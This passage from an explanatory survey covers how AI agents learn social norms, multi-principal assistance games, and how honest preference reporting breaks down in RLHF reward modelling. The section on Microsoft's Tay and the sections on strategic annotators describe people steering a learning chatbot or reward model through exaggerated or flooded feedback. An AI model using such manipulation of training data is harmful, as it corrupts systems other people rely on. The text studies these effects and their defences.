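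The agents in these experiments obey because their designers gave them a penalty for breaking rules they believe in, not because anyone punishes them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that designers can often build such a penalty into machines. Designers can't do this with people or with other companies' machines.

### Learning from disapproval

Drivers honk to show disapproval, and anyone nearby can hear. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) suggests that self-driving cars could learn local customs from a shared record of these honks. In the paper's simulations, agents express disapproval by zapping one another with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points and removes it for another 25 steps.

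Each agent has a *classifier*, a neural network that looks at a scene and predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. It learns from every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, counting a zap as disapproval and the absence of one as approval. The agent gets a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not, so it learns to punish what the group punishes. Because zaps hurt, it also learns by trial and error to avoid provoking them.

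In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour regrows about three times as fast as an even mixture. Half the agents get 2 points for eating a red berry, and the other half get 2 for a green one. Any other berry gives them 1 point. The group has to choose a colour, and each agent would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour.

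Agents with the classifier earned more as a group than otherwise similar agents without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. On average, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the field. In this game, agents zapped each other about as often with or without the classifier, so the gain came from aiming the zaps differently. Agents with the classifier also earned more in a second game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The gain was smaller when each agent learned only from the zaps it had seen itself.

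In the berry game, learning a norm helped agents agree on a colour but didn't help them choose a good one. Some groups settled on blue, which is nobody's favourite. If a few agents planted blue early on and the group punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the agents then punished anyone who changed the colour. Switching to red would have given eight agents 2 points per berry instead of 1, while the other eight would still have got 1. Any sensible vote between the two colours would have chosen red, but the agents had no way to vote, and those that tried to replant risked a zap.

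### Rules without an obvious purpose

The main objection to learning norms by observation is that the learner copies a group's pointless rules along with its useful ones. Groups can also invent pointless rules. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established rules to copy, the learners converged on shared ones, including a ban on moving while facing east.

Human groups have many rules with no obvious practical use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) imagine a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke them over a fire, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine trips recorded by ethnographers, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, mostly because they shot their game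 with a shotgun. A machine that kept only what helps an arrow fly would drop most of these practices. One man already makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and shafts 2.3 metres long. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, and "important" if it does. Silly rules can still matter a lot to the people who follow them. The paper's main claim is that members can learn from silly rules whether the group still enforces its rules. A person who wants to know whether neighbours would act against a thief may wait years for a theft, but can see every day how they react when someone breaks the dress code.

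In the paper's model, members meet in pairs under a rule drawn at random. When the rule is important, one of them gains 1 point if the other is willing to punish a violation and loses 1 if not. Members don't know how many others in the group would punish violations, and they can leave for a payoff of zero. Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones. If nine in ten rules are silly, a member sees ten interactions for every one that matters, and learns ten times as fast whether staying is worth the risk.

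In simulations with groups of 100, those with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm about enforcement and broke up faster after a real collapse in the number of punishers. Breaking up faster is better once members can expect to lose by staying. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Gillian Hadfield says members of such groups can answer the question "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?"

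Both effects depend on silly rules using up few points. Punishers in the model lose a fraction of a point in every interaction to show that they will punish. When they lost 0.02 points each time, groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. With 19 silly interactions for every important one, that adds up to 0.40 points per important interaction, a large share of the single point at stake. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them learn to enforce rules and comply with them.

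This is a good argument against making machines ignore every rule that has no visible use. But it doesn't show that any particular silly rule is worth keeping, or that a machine should copy everything it sees a group do. Awá men, for example, presumably have some habits that aren't rules, and nobody would mock a stranger for lacking them.

### Telling a rule from a habit

Language models already know a lot about norms from their training text, so testing whether they can learn a new one requires rules that the text did not contain. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made up 48 such rules. One required agents to write "brimble" instead of "because", and another required them to write more than 400 words. Two language-model agents that knew the rule answered difficult exam questions with a newcomer that did not. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the other two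 shared their reasoning, which improved the newcomer's answers. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

A newcomer with only a record of the last ten debates, including examples of correct behaviour, rarely learned the rule, even when it used a frontier model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The experimenters then added a separate component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's draft to fit. One version imitated the group's style, another first put the rule into words, a third tracked what each member seemed to expect, and a fourth compared messages the group had accepted with messages it had refused. These additions helped considerably, but results varied with the kind of rule and the underlying model.

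In a further test, the established agents had quirks that nobody enforced. The real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the agents also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One newcomer concluded that every response had to contain all four. The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more of the quirks it copied. Components that looked at refusals copied somewhat less, but the problem remained even when the experimenters penalised needless copying. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who also copy pointless actions, but do so less when they have another explanation for them.

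The test is harsh in one respect, because silence does not tell the newcomer what it did wrong. Human groups often do the same, and a guest may never learn why they weren't invited back. The Bayesian learner had a similar fault, since two-thirds of the rules it accepted were not ones the others had adopted. An extra "velmish" does little harm, but a hospital robot that treated every habit of the night shift as binding would cause more trouble.

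### Learning how much a group shares

The agents described so far learned from other programs. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues had agents learn from people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic.

Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, and the cook on the right has to walk much further. The left cook can help by putting an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this leaves less time to make soup. In the first of three one-minute rounds, each participant played on the left. The other cook asked for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. Participants did not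 know that this cook was a computer program.

In that round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21). In the second round, participants played on the right, and a randomly chosen half received help. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while those who did not behaved much as before.

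Oliveira and colleagues then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the first round, using 2,958 recordings of what players did after picking up an onion. Players gave the onion away in 476 of them. The method starts with an arbitrary reward function, trains an agent on it, compares how often the agent and the people end up in each situation, and adjusts the function to reduce the difference. The two resulting agents valued onions in their own pot about equally. Relative to a value of 1 for that, the agent trained on Latino players valued seeing the other cook with an onion at 0.27, and the agent trained on White players valued it at 0.08. In six new kitchen layouts, the agent trained on Latino players again put more value on sharing, without further training.

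The harder test used a different game, in which an agent with a good income could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent at each of 100 steps. The researchers transferred the two learned values by hand, replacing "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource". The agent trained on Latino players donated more often than the other. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out.

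This result is not surprising, because the researchers had set one agent to value the other player's money at 0.27 and the second agent to value it at 0.08. It shows that a learned reward can guide choices in a new setting, which a record of kitchen movements could not do, but not that the agents would predict people's choices there, because no people played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this with people, and cite a finding that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

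The agents also probably did not learn "cultural values" in any strong sense. Being helped for one minute changed how much people shared. Gender also seemed to affect behaviour, and women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group. Nobody asked participants whether they expected others to share or would object to someone who didn't, so the result concerns a tendency to share and may not involve a norm. Fitting one reward function to each group also treats individual differences among the 110 participants as noise, so a machine that acted on the Latino average would misjudge many of the Latino participants.

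### Unjust and outdated norms

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that can pick up generosity can also pick up prejudice. Children acquire racial biases by watching adults. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. This is more serious than copying a silly rule, because an unjust norm harms particular people, who may comply only because they fear punishment. A Bayesian learner that sees them comply cannot tell whether they are afraid or agree with the norm. In the berry game, agents that zap more often also supply more of the examples of disapproval. If people did the same, those most willing to punish would have the most influence on what the machine took to be the norm.

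Even a fair norm can become outdated. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of robots that learn from children's stories, which may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. Robots that act on these ideas could help them persist. Learning from current behaviour should reduce the problem, but does not remove it. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training their classifiers after a fixed period, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting that the group will disapprove. But once training stops, the classifier can't adapt to changes in the group's norms.

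Oliveira and colleagues propose filters that would block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what the filters block, and they can't decide that by watching the group.

Other researchers want machines to treat norms as provisional. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) regards many rules as stored agreements that save people from negotiating each case afresh. A machine would normally follow the rule, but when the rule no longer fits, it would work out what the people affected would agree to. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer apply once the emergency is over. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest something similar for their own agents. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers judgement more robust in principle than fixed rules when circumstances change.

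This works best when everyone would give the same answer, as they probably would about the road sign. When a norm favours some members of a group over others, those who benefit may see no reason to renegotiate it. A machine that only watches the group will mostly see people following the norm. To learn that some members want it changed, the machine has to give them a way to say so and then deal with conflicting answers.

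## One assistant with several people to serve

A couple who share a household robot will sometimes want different things from it. The assistance game with Harriet and her paperclips cannot represent this, because it has only one human, whose goals the robot shares. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several humans. A second paper with the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to get those humans to be honest about what they want.

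### A game that is no longer fully cooperative

In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one robot acts for N humans. Each human has a private reward function, R₁ to R_N, which the robot has to learn. The robot tries to maximise a social welfare function of these rewards, which in both papers is mostly their sum, while each human tries to maximise only her own reward. If there is only one human, the sum is just her reward, so she gains whenever the robot learns more about her. With two humans, the robot pursues R₁ + R₂ while the first human pursues only R₁, so she may do better if the robot believes something false.

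The papers concentrate on a version in which the humans go first. Each of them performs a task while the robot watches, and the robot then performs it in the way that seems best for the group. Call person *i*'s demonstration τᵢ, and let *g* be the method by which the robot turns all the demonstrations into its own behaviour. If she cares only about what the robot does later, she chooses the demonstration that maximises

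E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))]

Her demonstration then works like a ballot, because she can do only finitely many things in a limited number of steps, and *g* selects an outcome from everyone's choices as a voting rule does. Gibbard's theorem on strategyproof voting rules therefore applies, including his 1978 version for rules that use chance. A method can give every person a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it is a lottery over two kinds of procedure. In one kind, a single person chooses from a menu, and in the other, only two outcomes are possible, so neither is much use to a couple planning a week of dinners.

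The theorem didn't apply to the three evaluators who rated a chatbot's reply because their options lay on a line. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences over real tasks have such a simple structure, and they leave out payments, which economists often use to give people a reason to be honest. People might still be honest if a good lie were too hard to work out. Fickinger and colleagues tested this possibility on a widely used family of learning methods and found that good lies were not too hard to work out.

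### How exaggeration works

These methods are called *feature matching*. They describe behaviour by its features, such as the hours someone spends on each job, and assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that people choose better behaviour more often than worse, with probabilities that follow the same exponential formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. The robot pools the demonstrations and finds the one set of weights that makes them all most probable. At the best fit, the features of the robot's own behaviour equal, on average, the mean of the features it was shown:

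φ(robot) = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

A person who wants the robot's behaviour to have the features φ* can rearrange this to find what she should show it:

φ(τᵢ) = Nφ* − (the sum of everyone else's features)

Suppose Ann and Ben share a garden, and a robot will work in it for ten hours a week, dividing its time between vegetables and flowers. Ann wants it to spend six hours on the vegetables, and Ben wants two. The robot watches each of them garden and averages the hours they spend on vegetables. If both garden honestly, it will spend four hours on them. But Ann can raise the average to six by spending 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 hours on the vegetables. Ben would then need to spend minus six hours to bring the average down to two, and the closest he can get is zero. The robot then spends five hours on the vegetables, and neither Ann nor Ben can gain by changing what they do.

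Five hours is a tolerable result, but the robot has learned very little, because Ben would still have shown zero if he had wanted four hours instead of two.

In a real environment, walls and distances limit what a person can demonstrate, so she has to find the possible behaviour whose features come closest to her target. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Fickinger and colleagues built a solver for it and tested it on a five-by-six grid, with paths of 40 steps and three features. The second of two simulated humans gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first human valued only the first feature, which the second also valued, the second did best by following her honest path. When the first human valued only the third feature, which the second did not value, the solver found a misleading path that served the second better.

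The simulated manipulator knew the other human's path and the robot's learning method. People rarely know this much, but a rough exaggeration doesn't require it. Ann only has to guess that Ben wants fewer vegetables than she does.

### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that was supposed to learn conversation from the messages people sent it on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its replies.

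In their reading, Tay had several faults. Its users knew they could influence it, so they did not write as they would have written to each other. Microsoft wanted Tay to sound like a normal person, while the users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment that other users did not want. The pranksters got their way by sending a great many unusually extreme messages. The extreme content corresponds to Ann's ten hours of vegetables. The number of messages is a separate problem, which a cap on each user's influence might have reduced.

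The paper suggests that the trouble would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist message has consequences for the sender. That is probably right about racist messages, but employees also avoid calling a manager's plan foolish when they think it is. Fear of onlookers discourages some honest statements along with the dishonest ones. A better deterrent would penalize only people who act against their own wishes.

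### Making a lie costly

Someone who shows a robot what she likes by cooking dinner also has to eat the dinner. If she cooks something she dislikes in order to influence the robot, she pays for it that evening. Fickinger and colleagues call a learning method *collegial* when people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions in this way. Person *i* now chooses her demonstration to maximise

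β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))]

The first term is what she gets from the demonstration itself, and the second is what she gets from the robot afterwards. The number β is the weight of the first relative to the second.

Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Any demonstration other than her best loses her at least one point, which counts as β. A lie can gain her at most M from the robot. So if β is greater than M, honesty is her best strategy whatever the others do and whatever method the robot uses. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that a ballot matters to the voter only through its effect on the result.

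The condition is demanding. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the smallest possible loss from a lie may be a fraction γ of a point, and β must exceed M/γ. If a woman's favourite dish is worth 10 and her second favourite 9.9, β must be above 100. The paper also defines M as the largest reward for a single step. The argument works as stated for a robot that acts once, but over 40 steps the robot's behaviour could be worth up to 40M, and β would have to exceed that. In the grid experiment, the second human became honest once β passed 100, and total welfare then rose considerably.

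β also depends on how long people teach and how long the robot works. Fickinger and colleagues note that people put more weight on the demonstrations when they give more of them, and less when the robot will act more often. In one of their results, each person takes many turns at the controls before the robot acts once. If her best option is worth 0.5 and the next best 0.4, then with more than 50 turns she cannot gain by lying in over a tenth of them. A robot that watches a family cook for a month and then cooks for ten years is in a much worse position.

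A smaller cost can still help. Three people vote among three options, the option with most votes wins, and chance breaks ties. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. Take a voter who values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1, when the other two have voted for B and C:

| She votes for | Result | Value with β = 0 | Value with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | three-way tie | 0.33 | 0.5 + 0.33 = **0.83** |
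| B | B wins | **0.40** | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 |

If she has to live only with the group's choice, she abandons her favourite. If she also has to live with her own choice for just as long, she votes honestly. More generally, when only the group's choice affects a voter, she can gain by lying if her second choice has a value above 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible sets of utilities. With β equal to 1, she can gain only if twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her first by more than 1/3, which is true of one ninth. These fractions count voters who would gain by lying in at least one situation, so the share of dishonest votes could be much lower.

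Even when people demonstrate honestly, the robot may not learn which option is best for the group. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but it is nobody's favourite, so neither person would demonstrate it. The papers propose a robot that lets people take turns and carries out each person's choice only the first time she makes it, so she works down her list. An option gets one point when it is someone's first choice, half a point when it is a second choice and a third of a point when it is a third choice. The robot then draws an option at random in proportion to the points. It may also stop early and pick any option, which gives people a reason to choose their favourites first. In the worst case, the ratio between the best possible welfare and what this robot achieves grows no faster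 than √(m log m) for *m* options. That is a good guarantee for a robot that sees only choices, but in the example it would pick the middle option only about 30% of the time.

### Do annotators' clicks have consequences?

A contractor who compares two chatbot replies gets the same fee whichever she picks, and usually has no use for either. Her β is close to zero, so the collegial argument gives her no reason to be honest. If she also never uses the finished model, she has no reason to lie either, but she has little reason to think about her answer.

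Some evidence suggests this is a serious problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so averaging would not remove it. When they left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

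Developers could instead tie pay to the answers people give. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to elicit truthful opinions when nobody can immediately check the answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models workers who misreport to gain influence or money, and studies how to weight their answers so that they gain more by being honest over many rounds.

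Ordinary users come closer to the collegial condition. When someone asks a chatbot about her rash and picks one of two replies, she continues the conversation with that reply, so her choice affects her. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes ways to filter and weight comparisons from these unvetted users. Most of them probably care more about getting a useful reply than about slightly influencing a future model, though a political campaigner might care more about the influence.

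### When principals expect different things

Principals can also disagree about what will happen, and a robot can then sometimes offer each of them a better deal than a plain compromise. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows what such a robot has to do, building on *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017).

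In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this plan to an even split, though only one of them will get any cake.

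A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Here each principal judges the policies by her or his own beliefs. Desai and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must start with some weight for each principal and then, as observations come in, multiply that weight by the probability which the principal had given to them:

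current weight ∝ starting weight × P(what the robot has seen, according to that principal)

With equal starting weights, the cake example gives these scores:

| Robot sees | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.9 | 0.1 | **27** | 20 | 3 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | **27** |

The weights shift less when the principals disagree less. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6. Giving her everything would then score 18, and the robot would still split the cake. But if the robot got two independent red readings before cutting, her weight would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Giving her everything would then score 20.8, so she would get the whole cake. When the principals share beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule is the fixed weighted sum of Harsanyi's theorem.

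Desai and colleagues built such a robot for a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five slipped. In a world where no move slipped, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1.25. After eight successes that weight had grown about sixfold, and the robot turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the robot's first move slipped, which the first principal had believed impossible, so his weight immediately fell to zero.

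A bet that both sides welcomed at the start may look bad to the loser later. Desai and colleagues estimated what the second principal would expect at each point in the world without slips. His expectations stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, and the rule gives him no reason to continue. The rule also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs. It gives more influence to people who predict better, which is reasonable between two companies that have agreed to bet but harder to defend between a government and its citizens.

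### Strategic feedback in RLHF

Annotators who do care about the finished model can manipulate it much as Ann manipulates the gardening robot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer will combine their answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a reward function for each annotator and then combine the estimates.

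Suppose Dana cares only about humour in a chatbot's replies and Eli only about detail. Style A has half a unit of each, and style B has three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail. If both report honestly, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a system that maximises the total adopts A, and Dana gets 0.5. If Dana claims to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, her reported value for A falls to zero. A's total is then 0.5, so the system adopts B, which gives Dana 0.75 and Eli nothing. Maximising the lowest individual value instead of the total doesn't prevent such misreporting, because a labeller can pretend to be the one who is worst off.

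Even in a larger group, one labeller can manipulate the result by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, including her, but that is common in the style she wants. If her claim is treated as true, the system may adopt a style that is worth almost nothing to everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one that fully protects against misreporting, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. With ten labellers, for example, the first might value A at 1 and B at slightly less, while the other nine value B at nearly 1 and A at almost nothing. B is worth about ten in total and A about one, but a dictatorship of the first labeller picks A. By Gibbard's theorem, any deterministic strategyproof method other than a dictatorship allows only two outcomes, and everyone may dislike both.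 Using a randomised method does not improve the bound.

They then propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under stronger assumptions. It uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate how much weight she puts on each feature of a reply, and takes the median weight for every feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values that fit the data. If three labellers put weights of 3, 1 and −2 on detail, the third gains nothing by answering as if her weight were −100, because the median is still 1, just as the evaluator who wanted a low rating could not lower the median.

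This works only if the system can adjust each feature independently, which isn't always possible. For example, a reply can hardly be both very short and very detailed. Labellers may also gain a little by exploiting errors in the estimates, but the upper bound on this gain halves when they supply four times as many comparisons.

A median is robust because it ignores how strongly people feel, whether those feelings are sincere or invented. If 60 labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 give it −5, the median is positive, although the total is −140. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But in their proof they treat the median as converging on the average, which is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the middle but wrong in cases like the example above.

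*Random dictatorship* is a simpler way to get honest reports. The system draws one participant at random and does what that person reports wanting. Participants have no reason to lie, because their reports matter only if they are drawn. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues use this method as a benchmark in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). In their model, a developer can nearly always build a single system whose varied answers give each participant the same welfare on average as the lottery would.

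In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all of the achievable welfare, because it may follow a large majority with weak preferences and badly hurt a minority with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how often this happens with real choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The loss was limited in all four datasets, and smaller where people agreed more. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the features the researchers used to describe people's preferences. Random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies worse off than choosing between replies by coin toss would have.

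Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, resembles this lottery. In their model, it affects people's welfare as if the system answered each query by drawing a labeller at random and copying her choice. A labeller can then contribute at most one vote to each comparison, so Dana could not gain by claiming to hate detail. Nobody could gain by lying if labellers always chose the reply they preferred, but people with weak preferences are inconsistent. Someone who slightly prefers one reply might pick it six times in ten, and she can increase her influence by picking it every time.

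A designer who runs a random dictatorship must set each participant's chance of being drawn before any reports come in. In ordinary RLHF, these chances depend on who joins the pool of labellers and how many comparisons each one makes.

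## One reward model trained on many people's comparisons

Even when every labeller is honest, a developer who uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one reward model to all the labellers' comparisons is using a voting rule, the Borda count.

### The vote inside the training formula

Take one prompt with several possible answers, and let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*. Suppose that the developer knows all these shares and can give each answer any score, independently of the others. Bradley–Terry training looks for the scores *r* that minimise this sum, called the *loss*:

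L(r) = −Σ P(y over z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

The sum covers every ordered pair of answers. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, so σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share of people that the model predicts will prefer *y* to *z*. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the score of one answer *y*, this gives the first-order condition

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z)

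where both sums run over the rivals *z* of that answer. If both sides are divided by the number of rivals, the left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for *y*, and the right side is its actual average win rate. Training makes the two equal for every answer.

An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any rival, so it has a higher predicted average win rate. Since the predicted averages equal the actual ones, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate, which is the Borda count. The result still holds if developers add a small penalty on large scores, as they often do.

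Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this theorem to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the theorem for RLHF.

Suppose that people divide as the five voters did in the earlier example of the Borda count: 60% rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so the model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Solving the first-order condition gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, and these predictions:

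| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, and the first has the wrong winner, but the averages for A, B and C are exactly right. More data would not help, because these are already the best scores for a model fitted to the exact shares. If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it.

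The 60% could also restore A by pretending to rank B last. When an assistant has several principals, they have the same kind of incentive to misreport.

### Near-duplicate answers

C might be a copy of B with a clumsy sentence added. Everyone who compares the two prefers B, and that result counts as much as B's loss to A, even though nobody needed to consider C. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a language model, which often produces many versions of the same reply. The number of versions it happens to produce then affects which reply wins.

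The example is extreme in that its labellers notice the clumsy sentence every time. If they barely noticed it and chose between B and C almost at random, B's average would be about 0.45 and A would keep its lead. But with three or more different answers, even exact copies can change the winner. Suppose that 65% of people prefer a description of Paris about romance to one about art, 60% prefer romance to food, and 70% prefer art to food. Romance has the highest average win rate, 62.5%, against 52.5% for art. Adding three more copies of the food description changes these averages to 61% for romance and 63% for art. Art now wins because it beats food more often than romance does, and four of the five descriptions it is compared with are about food.

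Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) produced a reversal of this kind with trained networks in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They had a language model write answers to the request "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model trained on the original answers scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-copies of some answers, it scored descriptions about art highest.

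Their remedy is to give each answer a weight for how unusual it is. Imagine all possible answers as points on a map, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the map that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. In the paper's example the map is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at three of its corners:

| Answer's position | Weight with three answers | Weight after adding a near-copy |
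|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-copy's weight comes from the answer it resembles, and the other two weights hardly change. Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers, which leads to a weighted Borda count. In the invented Paris figures, the four food descriptions would share the weight of one, and romance would win again. When Procaccia and colleagues used this weighting in their experiment, adding the near-copies left the averages roughly the same.

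Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is stable if people's opinions of two answers become more alike as the answers do. The labellers who always notice the clumsy sentence break this assumption. If A has half the total weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still wins, and A wins only if C's weight is below a fifth. Weighting therefore works better for copies that people can hardly tell apart than for copies that are reliably a little worse.

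The method also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for a fixed map, so the developer has to decide when two answers count as close. A measure based on wording would treat two replies about a medicine as near-copies if they differ only in recommending 5 milligrams or 50. Much of the map may also correspond to nothing anyone would write, and if the map is weighted uniformly, an answer near a large empty region gets extra weight.

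It is unclear how much copies matter in practice. Procaccia and colleagues say that their experiment shows only that the problem can occur, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply by topic. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but an answer often appears only once in a real dataset. They suggest grouping similar answers first, which again requires a measure of similarity.

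### Hidden context

A reward model scores an answer without information about who judged it or by what standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions she received, and even the day of the week if it affects her choices.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. The company asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most of the users have well-off parents and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point each from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant would then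 benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but in four comparisons out of five the user would prefer the response without it.

The Borda count replaces strength of feeling with rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is an average of percentiles. Each person's percentile for an answer is the share of answers that she likes less. Even an answer that would change a student's life can rank no higher than first on her list. This also has an advantage, because a few people with extreme preferences could dominate a method that gave full weight to intensity.

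*Distributional preference learning* is their method for detecting hidden context. Instead of one score, the model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the model predicts that people will prefer *y* to *z* with probability

Φ( (μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second, *categorical* version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. If an answer beats excellent rivals almost as often as it beats terrible ones, the best fit gives it a wide distribution. The width represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate. It does not show who disagrees or why. And if there are only two answers and people split evenly between them, a wide distribution and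 a narrow one fit equally well.

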